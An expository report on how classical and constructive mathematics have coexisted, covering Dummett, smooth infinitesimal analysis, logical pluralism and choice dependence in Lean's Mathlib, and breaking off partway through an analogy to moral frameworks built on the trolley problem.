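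Westerståhl asks why the conflict would persist if the two sides were only speaking different languages. One reason is that Brouwer never offered his mathematics as an optional language. Bell notes in *Constructivity in Mathematics* that intuitionists regard their theorems as valid for all intelligent beings, even though they describe mathematics as mental construction. Dummett went further and called the classical notion of truth unintelligible. Carnap tolerated any language with clear rules, which assumes that rules are enough to give classical mathematics a meaning, and Dummett denied this.

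Carnap's view also fits classical mathematicians poorly. Westerståhl objects to the related idea that mathematicians merely study what follows from chosen axioms. They worked on Fermat's last theorem for some 350 years because they wanted to know whether it was true, and nearly all think they now know.

### Dummett's case for revising logic

Dummett's argument starts from how people learn and use language:

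1. What a speaker means by a statement must be able to show in how they use it. Otherwise nobody could learn its meaning from other people or tell whether they had understood it.
2. On the classical account, to understand a statement is to know what it would be for it to be true, whether or not anyone could ever find out.
3. Nobody has a method that is sure to settle a statement like Goldbach's conjecture. Speakers therefore cannot show that they know what it would be for it to be true without anyone being able to tell. They can only show that they would recognise a proof or a refutation.
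4. So the meaning of a mathematical statement must lie in what counts as a proof of it.
5. If that is what statements mean, nothing justifies asserting "P or not P" for every P.

If the argument works, classical mathematicians have got into a habit of inference that no meaning of "or" supports, rather than choosing a different meaning for the word. This makes Dummett a monist, someone who thinks that only one logic is correct, and a revisionist, since most mathematicians would have to change how they reason.

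The first step is the weakest because, as Potter argued, a demand for display strict enough to rule out classical truth also threatens much of intuitionist arithmetic. A classical mathematician can add that people do display their understanding of the classical "or" by using excluded middle fluently and agreeing about the results.

Dummett's answer was that a practice of inference needs more than general agreement, because its rules must fit together. For each logical word, one rule governs when you may introduce it and another governs what you may conclude from it, and the second should allow no more than the first justifies. For example, you may assert "if A then B" when you can derive B from the assumption A, so all you may conclude from it, once you have A, is B. The intuitionist rules pass this test. Double negation elimination, which takes you from "not not P" to P, fails it. You may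 assert "not not P" when you can derive an absurdity from "not P", and that derivation doesn't give you a proof of P.

Restall replies that the result depends on what counts as a proof. Suppose that people can deny statements as well as assert them, that asserting and denying the same statement is a contradiction, and that people may assert a statement if denying it leads to a contradiction. Excluded middle then follows without any change to the rules for "or" and "not". Denying "P or not P" leads to a contradiction by the same steps as in the earlier constructive proof of "not not (P or not P)", so people may assert it.

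This suggests that the two sides could follow the same rules for "or" and "not" and differ only over whether ruling out a denial is enough to justify an assertion. Dummett could object that the added rule is double negation elimination in another form. That seems fair, but to reject the rule he would have to return to his theory of meaning, because the requirement that the rules fit together isn't enough by itself.

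Restall also found Dummett reasoning classically. In a late book on philosophy, Dummett twice called something "undeniable" and evidently expected readers to conclude that it was true.

### Infinitesimals whose squares are zero

Someone who thinks only classical logic is correct can treat Bishop's mathematics as the part of classical mathematics that avoids certain axioms. Smooth infinitesimal analysis, which grew out of a proposal by William Lawvere and Anders Kock, is harder to treat this way because it contradicts classical analysis.

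In the seventeenth century mathematicians found the slope of the curve x² by increasing x by an infinitely small amount e. The new height is x² + 2xe + e². They dropped e² and concluded that the height had grown by 2x times e, so the slope is 2x. The answer is right, but dropping e² looked like cheating, since e was not supposed to be zero. In smooth infinitesimal analysis e² really is zero. Let D be the set of all numbers whose square is zero. The theory's main axiom is:

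> For every function f on D there is exactly one number b such that f(e) = f(0) + b × e for every e in D.

Every curve is therefore perfectly straight over an infinitely small distance, and b is its slope. Because there is exactly one such b, we can cancel infinitesimals, meaning that if a × e = b × e for every e in D, then a = b. Hellman (2006), in *Mathematical pluralism*, says that the theory recovers most of the classical analysis that scientists use, without using limits.

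Excluded middle makes the theory inconsistent. (In what follows, "nonzero" means only "not equal to zero", and the theory lets one divide by any nonzero number.)

1. Take any e in D. If e were nonzero, one could divide e² = 0 by e and get e = 0, a contradiction. So e is not nonzero.
2. By excluded middle, e is either zero or nonzero. So e is zero, and D contains nothing but 0.
3. Then 0 × e = 1 × e for every e in D, because both sides are 0.
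4. Cancelling e gives 0 = 1.

Only the second step uses excluded middle. Without excluded middle, the theory proves that no member of D is nonzero and also that 0 is not the only member of D. A classical mathematician would conclude that D has a nonzero member, but a constructivist can't, because showing that not everything in D is zero doesn't produce an example of a nonzero member. The theory also proves that not every number is either zero or nonzero. As in the Russian school, this refutes only the general law, and no particular number is a counterexample. According to Lambek (2007), the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already observed that admitting infinitesimals would mean giving up excluded middle.

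A classical mathematician can't dismiss smooth infinitesimal analysis as incoherent, because it is consistent if ordinary set theory is. Mathematicians have shown this by using ordinary set theory to build models of it called toposes, which are mathematical universes that behave much like the universe of sets but usually obey intuitionistic logic. Anyone working inside the theory has to give up excluded middle while doing so, even if they accept it elsewhere.

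It is less clear why excluded middle should fail there. Avoiding a contradiction is a good reason to drop the law, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with it. A common explanation is that excluded middle would let one define a function that equals 1 at zero and 0 everywhere else, whereas a smooth world contains no functions that jump. Hellman thinks arguments from smoothness beg the question and suggests looking to the logic of vague words instead.

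Hellman and Shapiro (2025) develop the suggestion in *A Classical-Modal Interpretation of Smooth Infinitesimal Analysis*. They start with classical logic and add the word "determinately", which obeys the rules Gödel gave for "it is provable that". They use Gödel's translation to turn statements of the theory into classical ones. In their interpretation, it is indeterminate whether an infinitesimal is identical with zero, which explains why nobody may assume that it either is or isn't zero.

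Hellman and Shapiro's interpretation of smooth infinitesimal analysis requires them to accept indeterminate identity. The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1978 that identity cannot be indeterminate. If it were indeterminate whether a is b, then b would have the property of being indeterminately identical with a. But a lacks that property, since a is determinately itself, so a and b would be different things after all. Hellman and Shapiro reject this argument, and they translate "=" with a substitute relation to avoid contradicting the theory's own treatment of identity. If their interpretation succeeds, a classical logician can make sense of a theory that contradicts classical analysis and explain why it needs a weaker logic. That would make smooth infinitesimal analysis easier to tolerate, but it would weaken the case that classical logic is not the whole truth.

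### Can two logics both be correct?

JC Beall and Restall gave the best-known argument for a yes in *Logical Pluralism* (2006):

1. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true.
2. This leaves open what a case is. A classical logician considers complete cases, in which every statement is either true or false. An intuitionist considers stages of construction, at which people may have established neither P nor "not P".
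3. Both choices give a relation that deserves the name of logic. In both, conclusions follow necessarily and because of their form, and someone who accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion has made a mistake.
4. So there is more than one correct logic.

Beall and Restall's account suits Bishop's mathematics well. They can say that "P or not P" is true in every complete case, and that constructivists rightly refuse to use it because it may not hold at every stage. The account suits smooth infinitesimal analysis less well, because that theory implies that not every number is either zero or nonzero. This cannot be true in any complete case, so a stage at which the theory holds could never grow into one.

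In *Varieties of Logic* (2014), Stewart Shapiro starts from consistent and fruitful theories, such as smooth infinitesimal analysis, that become inconsistent if one adds excluded middle. He takes from Hilbert the idea that a consistent set of axioms is enough to describe a legitimate mathematical structure, and he thinks it would be wrong to reject these theories because of a law they were never meant to obey. He therefore concludes that validity is relative to a structure, with classical logic correct for some structures and intuitionistic logic for others. In his view, whether "or" means the same in each has no fixed answer, because it depends on what the people comparing the theories are interested in.

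Priest (2024), in *Mathematical Pluralism*, also defends a plurality of structures, each with its own internal logic and all equally legitimate as pure mathematics. But in 2021 he denied that Shapiro's conclusion follows. The rules of intuitionistic logic preserve truth in the structure that smooth infinitesimal analysis describes, whereas Priest takes logic to be about preserving truth itself. A mathematician can follow a structure's internal logic without adopting it for reasoning in general, just as someone can know that a pawn never moves backwards in chess without thinking that this is a law about small pieces of wood. If Priest is right, fruitful non-classical theories support pluralism about mathematical structures but leave open whether there is one correct logic.

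Pluralists also disagree about whether the structures really exist. Jonas, in *Mathematical Pluralism and Indispensability*, describes Mark Balaguer's view that every logically possible mathematical object exists. This would explain how two theories can both be true, since each describes its own part of mathematical reality, and how people can know about mathematical objects, since they need only know that a theory is consistent. But smooth infinitesimal analysis is consistent by intuitionistic standards and inconsistent by classical ones, so we can't apply Balaguer's principle to it until we decide which logic "logically possible" refers to. People also commonly believe in mathematical objects because science can't do without them, but Jonas argues that this reason can justify belief in at most one mathematical universe.

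Other pluralists make weaker claims. The 2004 version of Davies's *A Defence of Mathematical Pluralism* starts from how mathematicians work, which it analyses in terms of background conventions, context, content and intuition. The published version (2005) argues that classical and constructive mathematics are each valid activities within their own contexts. Hellman and Bell's *Pluralism and the Foundations of Mathematics* (2006) uses the controversy to illustrate the hypothesis that a sufficiently rich subject may need several approaches. Both conclusions are plausible, and Bishop's recovery of analysis supports them. But an activity can be valid, and an approach necessary, even if its standard of truth is incorrect. These arguments show that both kinds of mathematics are worth pursuing, which a classical mathematician or an intuitionist could accept without becoming a pluralist about truth.

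### Which conclusions should a pluralist believe?

Priest and other critics have asked logical pluralists what to do when the logics they accept differ. Suppose some true axioms imply a theorem by classical logic but not by intuitionistic logic. Should we believe the theorem?

Beall and Restall can answer that we should accept a theorem with only a classical proof, because classical reasoning never leads from truth to falsehood, but that we shouldn't claim to have a construction. This advice is sensible, but it makes classical logic the standard for what is true and uses intuitionistic logic only to identify which truths come with a method. Brouwer questioned whether a classical proof establishes the theorem at all, and Beall and Restall agree with Hilbert that it does.

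A classical monist can say much the same without calling it pluralism. On this view, constructive mathematics studies what people can compute, and "there exists" in a constructive theorem means that someone can find the object. Westerståhl reports that intuitionists reject this description because they think one must study computable functions constructively too. To see why, let f be the function that always has the value 1 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and always 0 if it is false. Classically, f is computable because one of two very short programs computes it, but nobody knows which. Kleene's realizability avoids this problem for general theorems by requiring a single program that handles every case. For a single open problem, though, some program always gives the right answer, so "Goldbach's conjecture is true or false" classically has a realizer, even though constructivists decline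 to assert it.

Restall's more recent answer depends on what people are trying to do. If they want to settle an issue, ruling out "no" leaves only "yes", so "P or not P" is true. If they have agreed to assert only what they can back with a construction, "P or not P" fails to meet that standard, much as evidence that wins a civil case may not be enough in a criminal trial. He adds that each practice gives something up. Classical reasoners may assert "P or Q" without grounds for either, and constructive reasoners can report that a question is open only by talking instead about what they know.

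The comparison with courts explains how one person can use both standards. It wouldn't satisfy Dummett, because civil and criminal courts agree on what it means for the defendant to have done the act and differ only in how much evidence they require. Dummett denied that anything beyond the existence of a proof makes a mathematical statement true.

Shapiro can reply to Priest's question by asking which structure the theorem is about. This works for smooth infinitesimal analysis, whose numbers differ from the classical ones, but less well for arithmetic, where both sides seem to be talking about the same 0, 1, 2 and so on. He also needs some logic to compare structures, and whichever he picks will look privileged. The constructive mathematician Andrej Bauer accepts a more thorough relativism on his blog Mathematics and Computation (2012). He prefers "relativist" to "pluralist" because he thinks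 there are many mathematical worlds and that the mathematical method itself belongs to one of them. This avoids choosing a privileged logic, but it leaves no neutral standpoint from which to say that Brouwer and Hilbert are both right.

### Computation inside classical proofs

Most of these positions assume that logic distinguishes constructive from classical mathematics. Sanders (2017), in *To Be or Not to Be Constructive*, challenges this assumption using non-standard analysis, which Bishop placed at the opposite pole from constructive mathematics. Unlike the infinitesimals of smooth infinitesimal analysis, those of non-standard analysis obey excluded middle, and their squares are even smaller but not zero.

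Sanders uses a version in which some numbers have the label "standard", including every number one can name individually, such as 1 or π. A function f is continuous at a standard point x if f(y) is infinitely close to f(x) whenever y is infinitely close to x. This definition doesn't mention any calculation, but one of the theory's axioms turns it into a more familiar statement. For every standard whole number k there is a standard whole number N such that f(y) is within 1/k of f(x) whenever y is within 1/N of x. If one reads "standard" as "computable", the statement gives a way to find N from k. Bishop required every continuous function to come with essentially this rule.

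According to Sanders, a large part of classical non-standard analysis has computational content of this kind. Some of its axioms are highly non-constructive, but the proofs use them mainly to move between the ordinary numbers and the extended ones. The steps between those moves often involve little more than adding long finite sums. He finds that excluded middle becomes "computationally inert" in this setting, so using it does not destroy the algorithm.

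Friedman's theorem showed that some classical proofs in arithmetic contain algorithms. Sanders's work extends the point to analysis, and to a theory that Bishop considered beyond rescue. Mathematicians who want constructive proofs for their algorithms therefore have less reason to treat excluded middle as the dividing line. Brouwer would have been unmoved, since a lack of algorithms was never his reason for rejecting excluded middle.

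## Is this coexistence or a classical victory, and what has kept the peace?

It is both coexistence and a classical victory. Classical mathematics has won over most mathematicians, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it, not intuitionistic mathematics, remains the widely practised kind. But a minority has worked by a stricter standard for about a century, and nobody is trying to stop them. The peace seems to depend mostly on the minority placing almost no burden on the majority, and on the two sides rarely having to decide anything together.

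### How large is the minority?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share of mathematics papers that are constructive. The share would be hard to measure because much constructive work appears in logic and computer science, and mathematicians who happen to avoid excluded middle seldom mention it. Crosilla describes a "flourishing" of constructive approaches and a growing variety of research groups since Bishop's book, but gives no figures.

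Bourget and Chalmers' *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on 100 questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 54% of the 1,415 who answered the question about logic accepted or leaned towards classical logic, and 26% accepted or leaned towards non-classical logic. Non-classical logic includes several alternatives besides intuitionistic logic, such as logics that tolerate contradictions, so support for intuitionistic logic is presumably well below 26%.

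Another question was about the foundations of mathematics, and PhilPapers' *Foundations of mathematics* breaks down the 600 answers. Structuralism, the view that mathematics describes structures rather than particular objects, got 21%. Constructivism or intuitionism got 15%, the same as set theory. Formalism, Hilbert's school, got 6%, so Brouwer's side is now more than twice as popular as Hilbert's among philosophers. Another 23% of the respondents were undecided.

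We can't infer much about mathematicians from this. A philosopher can favour constructivism as an account of what mathematics is and still accept every classical proof. Another 522 philosophers skipped the question or felt they didn't know enough to answer it.

### Which logic do proof assistants use?

Proof assistants are a better measure of practice because they record which principles each proof uses. Two of the main ones, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Agda, are built on constructive logic, and in both a proof is a kind of program. Users who want excluded middle can add it as an assumption.

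Lean has a similar core, but its standard library adds three axioms. Brasca and Clemente (2026), in *Synthetic Differential Geometry in Lean*, explain that two of them are compatible with constructive logic. The third is the axiom of choice, and all classical reasoning in Lean goes through it. Lean doesn't need excluded middle as a separate axiom, because it follows from choice by an argument that Radu Diaconescu published in 1975. In outline, take any statement P:

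1. Let U be the set that contains 0, and also contains 1 if P is true. Let V be the set that contains 1, and also contains 0 if P is true.
2. Neither set is empty, so the axiom of choice gives a function that picks a member u of U and a member v of V. Each is either 0 or 1, so we can check whether they are equal.
3. Suppose u and v are different. If P were true, U and V would be the same set, and the function would have picked the same member from it. So P is false.
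4. Suppose u and v are equal. If both are 0, then V contains 0, and if both are 1, then U contains 1. Either way, P is true.

So P is either true or false. The countable choice that Bishop accepted doesn't lead to this result, because it involves picking an object for each whole number and never requires making the same choice for two descriptions of one set.

In 2026, several people counted how much of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, depends on choice, and got very different answers. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) finds that only 169 of the library's entries, or "declarations", invoke choice directly, and suggests that the vast majority of Mathlib's reasoning is constructive. But a theorem that uses excluded middle depends on choice indirectly, as does everything built on that theorem.

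Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings*, followed these indirect links and found that 171,522 of 471,260 declarations, or 36%, depend on choice. Many declarations are definitions or small technical facts. Among 42,355 theorems whose proofs he could trace step by step, the share was 74%. Brasca (2026), in *Make mathlib less dependent on choice*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, reported that 387,254 declarations depend on choice, roughly 55% of the total in Mathlib and the software it relies on. That extra software can't easily explain the gap between 36% and 55%, since more than nine-tenths of it would have to use choice. The two counts probably also cover different versions of the library or use different definitions of a declaration.

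But none of these numbers measures how much mathematics needs excluded middle. Mendoza-Smith classifies the particular proof recorded for a theorem, not the theorem itself. Brasca found that choice was used even in writing the number 2 and in proving that there are finitely many whole numbers below a given n. He often traced such cases to a single use of an automatic tool called "grind", which always argues by contradiction. He freed 1,981 declarations from choice by changing a few basic proofs about lists.

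A second result from Mendoza-Smith also suggests that most of this dependence is shallow. He trained a neural network only on constructive proofs, each reduced to a list of the kinds of step it uses, and then measured how unusual classical proofs looked by comparison. Proofs of theorems two citations away from the axiom of choice looked more unusual than constructive ones about 85% of the time. At nine or more citations away, the figure was 51%, close to chance. The measure ignores what each step is about, so it can't show that the distant proofs are constructive in substance. But the result fits Brasca's experience that much of the library consists of ordinary reasoning on top of a few classical lemmas.

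### A failed revolution or a lasting niche?

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that sciences sometimes change by revolution, in which one framework replaces another and the two lack a common language for comparing them. In *Intuitionism As A Kuhnian Revolution In Mathematics* (2000), Bruce Pourciau argues that a general move to Brouwer's intuitionism would have been a revolution in Kuhn's full sense, because an intuitionist language can't preserve the meanings of some classical statements, so those statements would have become unintelligible. He suggests, more tentatively, that only "accidental" historical factors may have prevented it.

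There were accidents, such as Hilbert's illness, but the quarrel over the *Annalen* can't explain why intuitionism won so few followers outside Germany. Bishop later offered a clearer and more conventional programme and faced no Hilbert, yet he converted few mathematicians. This was something like a second trial, though not an entirely fair one, because another forty years of classical results had accumulated by 1967. Bishop's lack of converts still makes it less likely that a few accidents decided the matter in the 1920s.

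If intuitionism was a failed revolution, it was an unusual one, because there are still intuitionists. *Truth and Experience of Truth* recalls a 1960 prediction by Nicolas Bourbaki, the pen name of an influential group of mostly French mathematicians, that intuitionism would probably be remembered "only as a historical blip". It finds that, half a century later, intuitionism has survived in a sort of peaceful coexistence with classical mathematics, and that people are forgetting the controversy and now tend to see intuitionism as one part of logic, mathematics and philosophy.

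A niche can also disappear by absorption, and there are some signs of this. Brasca avoids excluded middle because he wants to formalise a theory of infinitesimals whose squares are zero, and that theory is inconsistent with excluded middle. He doesn't claim that the law is wrong elsewhere. Constructive logic has become something a classical mathematician can use for one project before returning to classical logic. If everyone used it that way, there would no longer be a community with a different standard of proof, even though constructive logic would still be in use.

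That hasn't happened yet. Mathematicians in Bishop's tradition still prefer constructive proofs on principle, and Crosilla reports that they find much of classical mathematics unappealing because it lacks a clear computational meaning. So "lasting niche" describes the present situation better than "failed revolution", though constructive logic may be more likely to last than constructivism.

### Six conditions that may keep the peace

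Six features of the mathematical case might explain why the two communities don't fight:

- **Compatibility.** Every constructive theorem is also a classical theorem.
- **Translation.** Constructivists can turn many classical results into ones they accept.
- **Checkable rules.** Both sides agree on whether a given proof follows given rules.
- **No forced joint choice.** The two sides seldom have to settle on one standard together.
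- **Separate uses.** Each kind of mathematics is good for something that the other does less well.
- **No claim to exclude.** Neither side claims a right to keep the other out.

One way to test them is to ask which of them held at different times.

| Condition | 1920s (open conflict) | 1930–1966 (quiet) | Since 1967 (peace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | No | No | Yes, for Bishop's mathematics |
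| Translation | Hardly, since Kolmogorov's went unnoticed | For arithmetic, from 1933 | For arithmetic, less for analysis |
| Checkable rules | On Hilbert's side only | Yes, once Heyting had published his | Yes |
| No forced joint choice | Not in 1928 | Mostly | Mostly |
| Separate uses | Few | Few | Yes, above all computing |
| No claim to exclude | No | Yes, for Heyting | Mostly |

The quiet years from 1930 to 1966 show that two of the conditions aren't necessary. Heyting kept Brouwer's choice sequences, so his mathematics wasn't compatible with the classical kind, and it had few uses of its own. He still lived in peace with classical mathematicians, though partly because his group was very small and its leader had stopped campaigning.

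Translation can't have ended the conflict, because Gödel and Gentzen published their translations more than four years after the fight over the *Annalen*. It can only have affected how easily constructivists can live beside a much larger body of classical work.

Checkable rules limit what people can quarrel about. In Lean, a short command lists the axioms behind any theorem, and a classical mathematician and a constructivist will see the same list. But Brasca points out that because Lean derives excluded middle from choice, it is hard to tell whether a proof needed all of choice or only excluded middle. And people who agree on which rules a proof uses may still quarrel about which rules to follow. Hilbert and Brouwer had little trouble seeing where a proof used excluded middle, but they fought over whether anyone should use it.

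The remaining possible causes are forced choices and claims to exclude the other side, which both changed at about the time the fighting stopped. But three periods are too few to separate causes that changed together, so the conditions need to be examined one by one.

### What would make a constructivist switch?

Compatibility and translation both affect what people lose by keeping their own standard. The model below is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers.

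Suppose that mathematicians have a library of results, and that it is worth b to someone who accepts all of it. A share p of the results come with constructive proofs. Of the rest, constructivists can use a share t, either by translating the results or by reworking the proofs. The library is then worth b(p + (1 − p)t) to a constructivist, who misses out on the remaining b(1 − p)(1 − t). If keeping one's own standard is worth a, a constructivist will stay as long as

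> a ≥ b(1 − p)(1 − t).

Let b = 1 and p = 0.01, so one result in a hundred has a constructive proof. If constructivists can use 80% of the classical results, they stay as long as a is at least 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. If they can use only 20%, a must be at least 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. If constructivists differ in how much they care, with values of a spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 80% of them stay in the first case and about 21% in the second.

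The number of constructivists hardly affects the threshold. If they doubled their output, to p = 0.02, it would fall only from 0.198 to 0.196, and if they stopped producing anything, it would rise only to 0.2. A small telephone network can collapse once people start leaving, because each departure makes it less useful to those who remain. A constructive minority of this size isn't in that danger, since its members get nearly everything they use from the majority. Changes in t and growth in the classical library affect them much more. If b doubled while p and t stayed the same, the threshold would double to 0.396.

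The counts from Mathlib give a rough estimate of t. Constructivists could use the existing proofs of about 26% of the traced theorems and 64% of all declarations, which would put the threshold at about 0.73 or 0.36. The real share is probably higher than either count, because many uses of choice are easy to remove. Constructivists also borrow from classical proofs without translating them. Bishop wrote that every theorem with a classical proof presents a challenge to find a constructive version and prove it.

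Classical mathematicians lose nothing by having constructivists around. They can still use all their own theorems, along with every new one proved in Bishop's style. They can't accept Brouwer's continuity theorem as it stands, but they can ignore it. So they have no reason to switch and little reason to drive constructivists out.

The model leaves out jobs, students and referees, all of which favour the majority. It also describes followers better than founders. Brouwer denied that a classical existence proof establishes that anything exists, so he saw little value in much of the classical library and would have stayed at almost any t. For a young analyst in 1925 who admired his arguments but relied on classical theorems, the choice would have depended more on t. Nobody could yet say how large t was, and Hilbert was telling everyone that it was small.

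### Did compatibility or computers revive constructive mathematics?

Brouwer's intuitionist school shrank, and the Arend Heyting Stichting gives Heyting's clear expositions most of the credit for the fact that intuitionism "did not simply bleed to death". Bishop started with almost no followers, but his school grew, and its work now fills handbooks. Compatibility might explain the difference, since Bishop dropped the principles that contradict classical mathematics.

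But computers arrived at the same time. Crosilla writes that the link between constructive mathematics and computing was at first only a possibility and was realized more recently. She also reports that computational content is now the main reason for working constructively. Without computers, a constructive school compatible with classical mathematics might have stayed as small as Heyting's.

The timing favours computers over compatibility as the explanation for constructive mathematics' acceptance. Bishop's mathematics was compatible with classical mathematics from the day his book appeared, but his lecture tour won few converts. Logicians received it better, and it spread as they and computer scientists developed formal systems for it. Mathematicians now also work on some constructive theories that contradict classical mathematics, such as the one Brasca is formalising, so a theory can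 find users without being compatible.

However, Bishop deserves some credit for the computers' effect. An appendix to his 1967 book already looked ahead to programming, and he left an unpublished manuscript, "How to compile mathematics into Algol" (Algol was a programming language of the time). The computer scientist Robert Constable credited Bishop's influence for the work that led to a large system for executing constructive proofs. Bishop's book helped bring about the use that later sustained his school, so computing isn't simply a rival explanation.

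Compatibility also brings an advantage that doesn't depend on computers. Crosilla cites Richman's comparison with algebra, in which a theorem about all groups is more general than one about commutative groups only, because it assumes less. In the same way, a proof without excluded middle holds in more settings, including inside toposes such as those that model smooth infinitesimal analysis. Brasca's "dream" is a tool that would turn a choice-free proof about modules, a basic kind of algebraic object, into a theorem about whole families of modules that vary over a space. Classical mathematicians want such theorems too, so they could value constructive proofs in geometry without caring about algorithms or doubting excluded middle.

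Computing may not keep protecting the constructive minority. Friedman and Sanders showed that many classical proofs also contain algorithms, so a programmer doesn't always need a constructive one. Lean's mathematicians had a constructive core but chose to build a classical library on top of it, which Mendoza-Smith describes as now the largest of its kind. He also tested the automatic proof tool aesop on 251 theorems from Mathlib, and it solved 20% of the constructive ones but only 1.5% of the classical ones. Theorems that avoid choice tend to be more elementary, and so easier to prove in any logic, so this gap may not reflect a practical advantage of constructive proofs. He found that a proof's unusualness helps predict failure even after controlling for its length, but length is only one part of difficulty.

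### When the two sides must share something

A journal can print constructive and classical papers side by side, as *Mathematische Annalen* did in the 1920s. But it has only one editorial board, and when Hilbert refused to serve on it with Brouwer in 1928, one of them had to leave.

This is the clearest case in the history of the dispute of the two sides having to make a choice together, and it led to their worst fight. Politics and personal grievances were at least as important as logic, so the case isn't clear evidence that different logics lead to conflict. But it does suggest that people who can ignore each other's theorems find it much harder to share control of an institution.

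University teaching also requires a joint choice, since most first-year students learn only one kind of analysis. Classical mathematicians make that choice because they outnumber constructivists, who mostly put up with it. This may be partly why Bishop's tone hardened again in his 1977 review of a calculus textbook.

The most recent shared decision concerns Mathlib, Lean's shared library. If two people want different proofs of a basic lemma, the library normally keeps only one, and every later theorem that uses the lemma depends on the axioms in that proof. In February 2026 Brasca asked the Lean community what it thought of reducing the library's dependence on the axiom of choice. The suggestion could have started a fight because it affected many people's work. One participant recalled that Lean's creator did not consider constructive reasoning important enough to protect from accidental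 damage.

Brasca avoided the fight by proposing to maintain a parallel version of the shared library, with as few differences as possible, for anyone who wanted it, rather than asking for the library itself to change. Some participants asked what the point was, but nobody told him to stop. Others suggested registering alternative proofs in a separate collection, or labelling the theorems that should continue to avoid the axiom of choice. One expected Mathlib to split eventually into versions for people working in different systems.

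This solution is possible in software because anyone can copy a library and change the copy. Brouwer could start a new journal, but he couldn't give it the prestige of the *Annalen*. Separation still creates extra work. Brasca expects that merging later updates into a heavily modified version can quickly become very difficult, and Brasca and Clemente warn that the extra work is likely to grow significantly in more advanced parts of mathematics.

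The discussion also showed where the majority's tolerance might end. One contributor did not mind keeping a basic part of Mathlib free of choice, as long as it stayed small and nobody had to sacrifice good design for it. Her example was a library on the mathematics of games, where choice lets users define a game almost as textbooks do. Without choice, a comparable definition needs hundreds of extra lines and an auxiliary concept of no mathematical interest. Classical mathematicians lose nothing when constructivists do their own work, but they would if they had to write their own proofs constructively.

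### Claiming to be right without excluding anyone

Unlike Heyting, Bishop still wanted to convert other mathematicians, but only by persuasion. The peace does not require each side to think the other equally right, since it has held with Bishop, who did not think this of classical mathematicians, and holds today with Wim Veldman, who does not either.

Veldman, a Dutch mathematician in Brouwer's tradition, rejects the idea that intuitionistic mathematics is an alternative kind of mathematics. He writes in *Intuitionism* that "Mathematics is intuitionistic mathematics." But he also describes Brouwer's revolution as a call for reflection, and Crosilla quotes him as saying that Brouwer's principles deserve discussion even among people who don't accept Brouwer's defence of them. He claims to be right about mathematics without claiming that anyone who disagrees should lose their job or their journal.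 So the peace requires people to show restraint in how they treat each other, but doesn't require them to be pluralists about truth.

Someone with a strong argument may find restraint harder to justify. Helen Billinge, who defended constructive mathematics against Hellman's examples from physics, argues that any adequate philosophical defence of it would show that classical mathematics is unacceptable, not merely that constructive mathematics is better. If she is right, constructivists who want to coexist can appeal only to mathematical advantages, such as theorems that hold in more settings and distinctions that classical logic can't express.

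Crosilla doesn't rule out a philosophical argument based on these advantages, but she agrees that Brouwer's and Dummett's arguments are too strong for most constructivists today. People who use classical proofs as a guide to new theorems can hardly call those proofs unintelligible, and Crosilla thinks constructivists would say they understand a classical theorem as clearly as any classical mathematician. On this account, they are tolerant because of how they work, rather than because they hold a principle that everyone deserves toleration.

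Neither side has had to show much restraint since 1928, because constructivists have never had the power to exclude classical mathematicians, who have had almost nothing to gain by excluding them.

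## Are moral frameworks related as the two kinds of mathematics are?

Moral frameworks are related in only some of the ways that classical and constructive mathematics are. Philosophers can restate the verdicts of many moral theories in a rival theory's terms, and nearly everyone agrees on some moral claims. But restating a verdict gives the rival theory's supporters no reason to accept it, the shared claims settle few of the disputed cases, and people who disagree about an act often can't each act on their own view.

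The argument by analogy runs:

1. Classical and constructive mathematicians work by different standards and have lived in peace for most of a century.
2. They can do so because of how the two kinds of mathematics are related. Each side can translate much of the other's work, they share a large common core, and they seldom have to settle on one standard together.
3. Moral frameworks are related to one another in the same ways.
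4. So minds that hold different moral frameworks, and reason well enough to see these relations, could also live in peace.

The history supports some parts of premise 2 better than others. Heyting's school coexisted peacefully with classical mathematicians even though its mathematics contradicted theirs, whereas the worst fight came when the two sides had to share a journal. So it would damage the analogy more if morality differed from mathematics over joint choices than if moral frameworks lacked a shared core.

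One example can test most of premise 3. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) uses a case called Footbridge, which Judith Jarvis Thomson described in 1985. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers. You are standing on a footbridge next to a large man whose body would stop the trolley. Pushing him would kill him, but it is the only way to save the five.

| Framework | What makes an act wrong | Pushing the man |
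|---|---|---|
| Traditional consequentialism | Another act would have better results | Right, since one death is better than five |
| Kantian ethics, after Immanuel Kant | It treats a person merely as a means to other people's ends | Wrong |
| Contractualism | Someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it | Wrong, if the man could reasonably reject any such principle |

### Turning a rival into consequentialism

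Some consequentialists agree that pushing is wrong, and they can express this by "consequentializing" a theory that forbids it. Consequentializing a theory means ranking outcomes so that the acts with the best outcomes are exactly the acts that are right according to the theory. Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) quotes a recipe from the philosopher James Dreier, which is to build the features of an act that matter to the theory into the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

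In Footbridge, what happens after the push is better than what happens otherwise, so the badness of pushing must lie in the killing itself. Suppose each death counts as −1 and each killing as a further −10. Pushing leads to one death and one killing, which makes −11. Not pushing leads to five deaths and no killing, which makes −5, so not pushing now has the better outcome. With eleven workers on the track the two options would tie, and with twelve you would have to push. For the duty not to push to hold however many lives are at stake, any killing must rank as worse than any number of deaths.

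Muñoz describes two variants of the trolley case that need further repairs. In the first, a villain started the trolley, so the five deaths would be killings too. In the second, you are the villain who started it.

| Case | Killings that count | Score if you push | Score if you don't | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | All | −11 | −5 | Don't push |
| A villain started the trolley | All | −11 | −55 | Push |
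| A villain started the trolley | Only yours | −11 | −5 | Don't push |
| You started the trolley | Only yours | −11 | −55 | Push |
| You started the trolley | Only those you commit now | −11 | −5 | Don't push |

This method can keep the verdict that pushing is wrong only if it uses a ranking that varies from person to person and from moment to moment.

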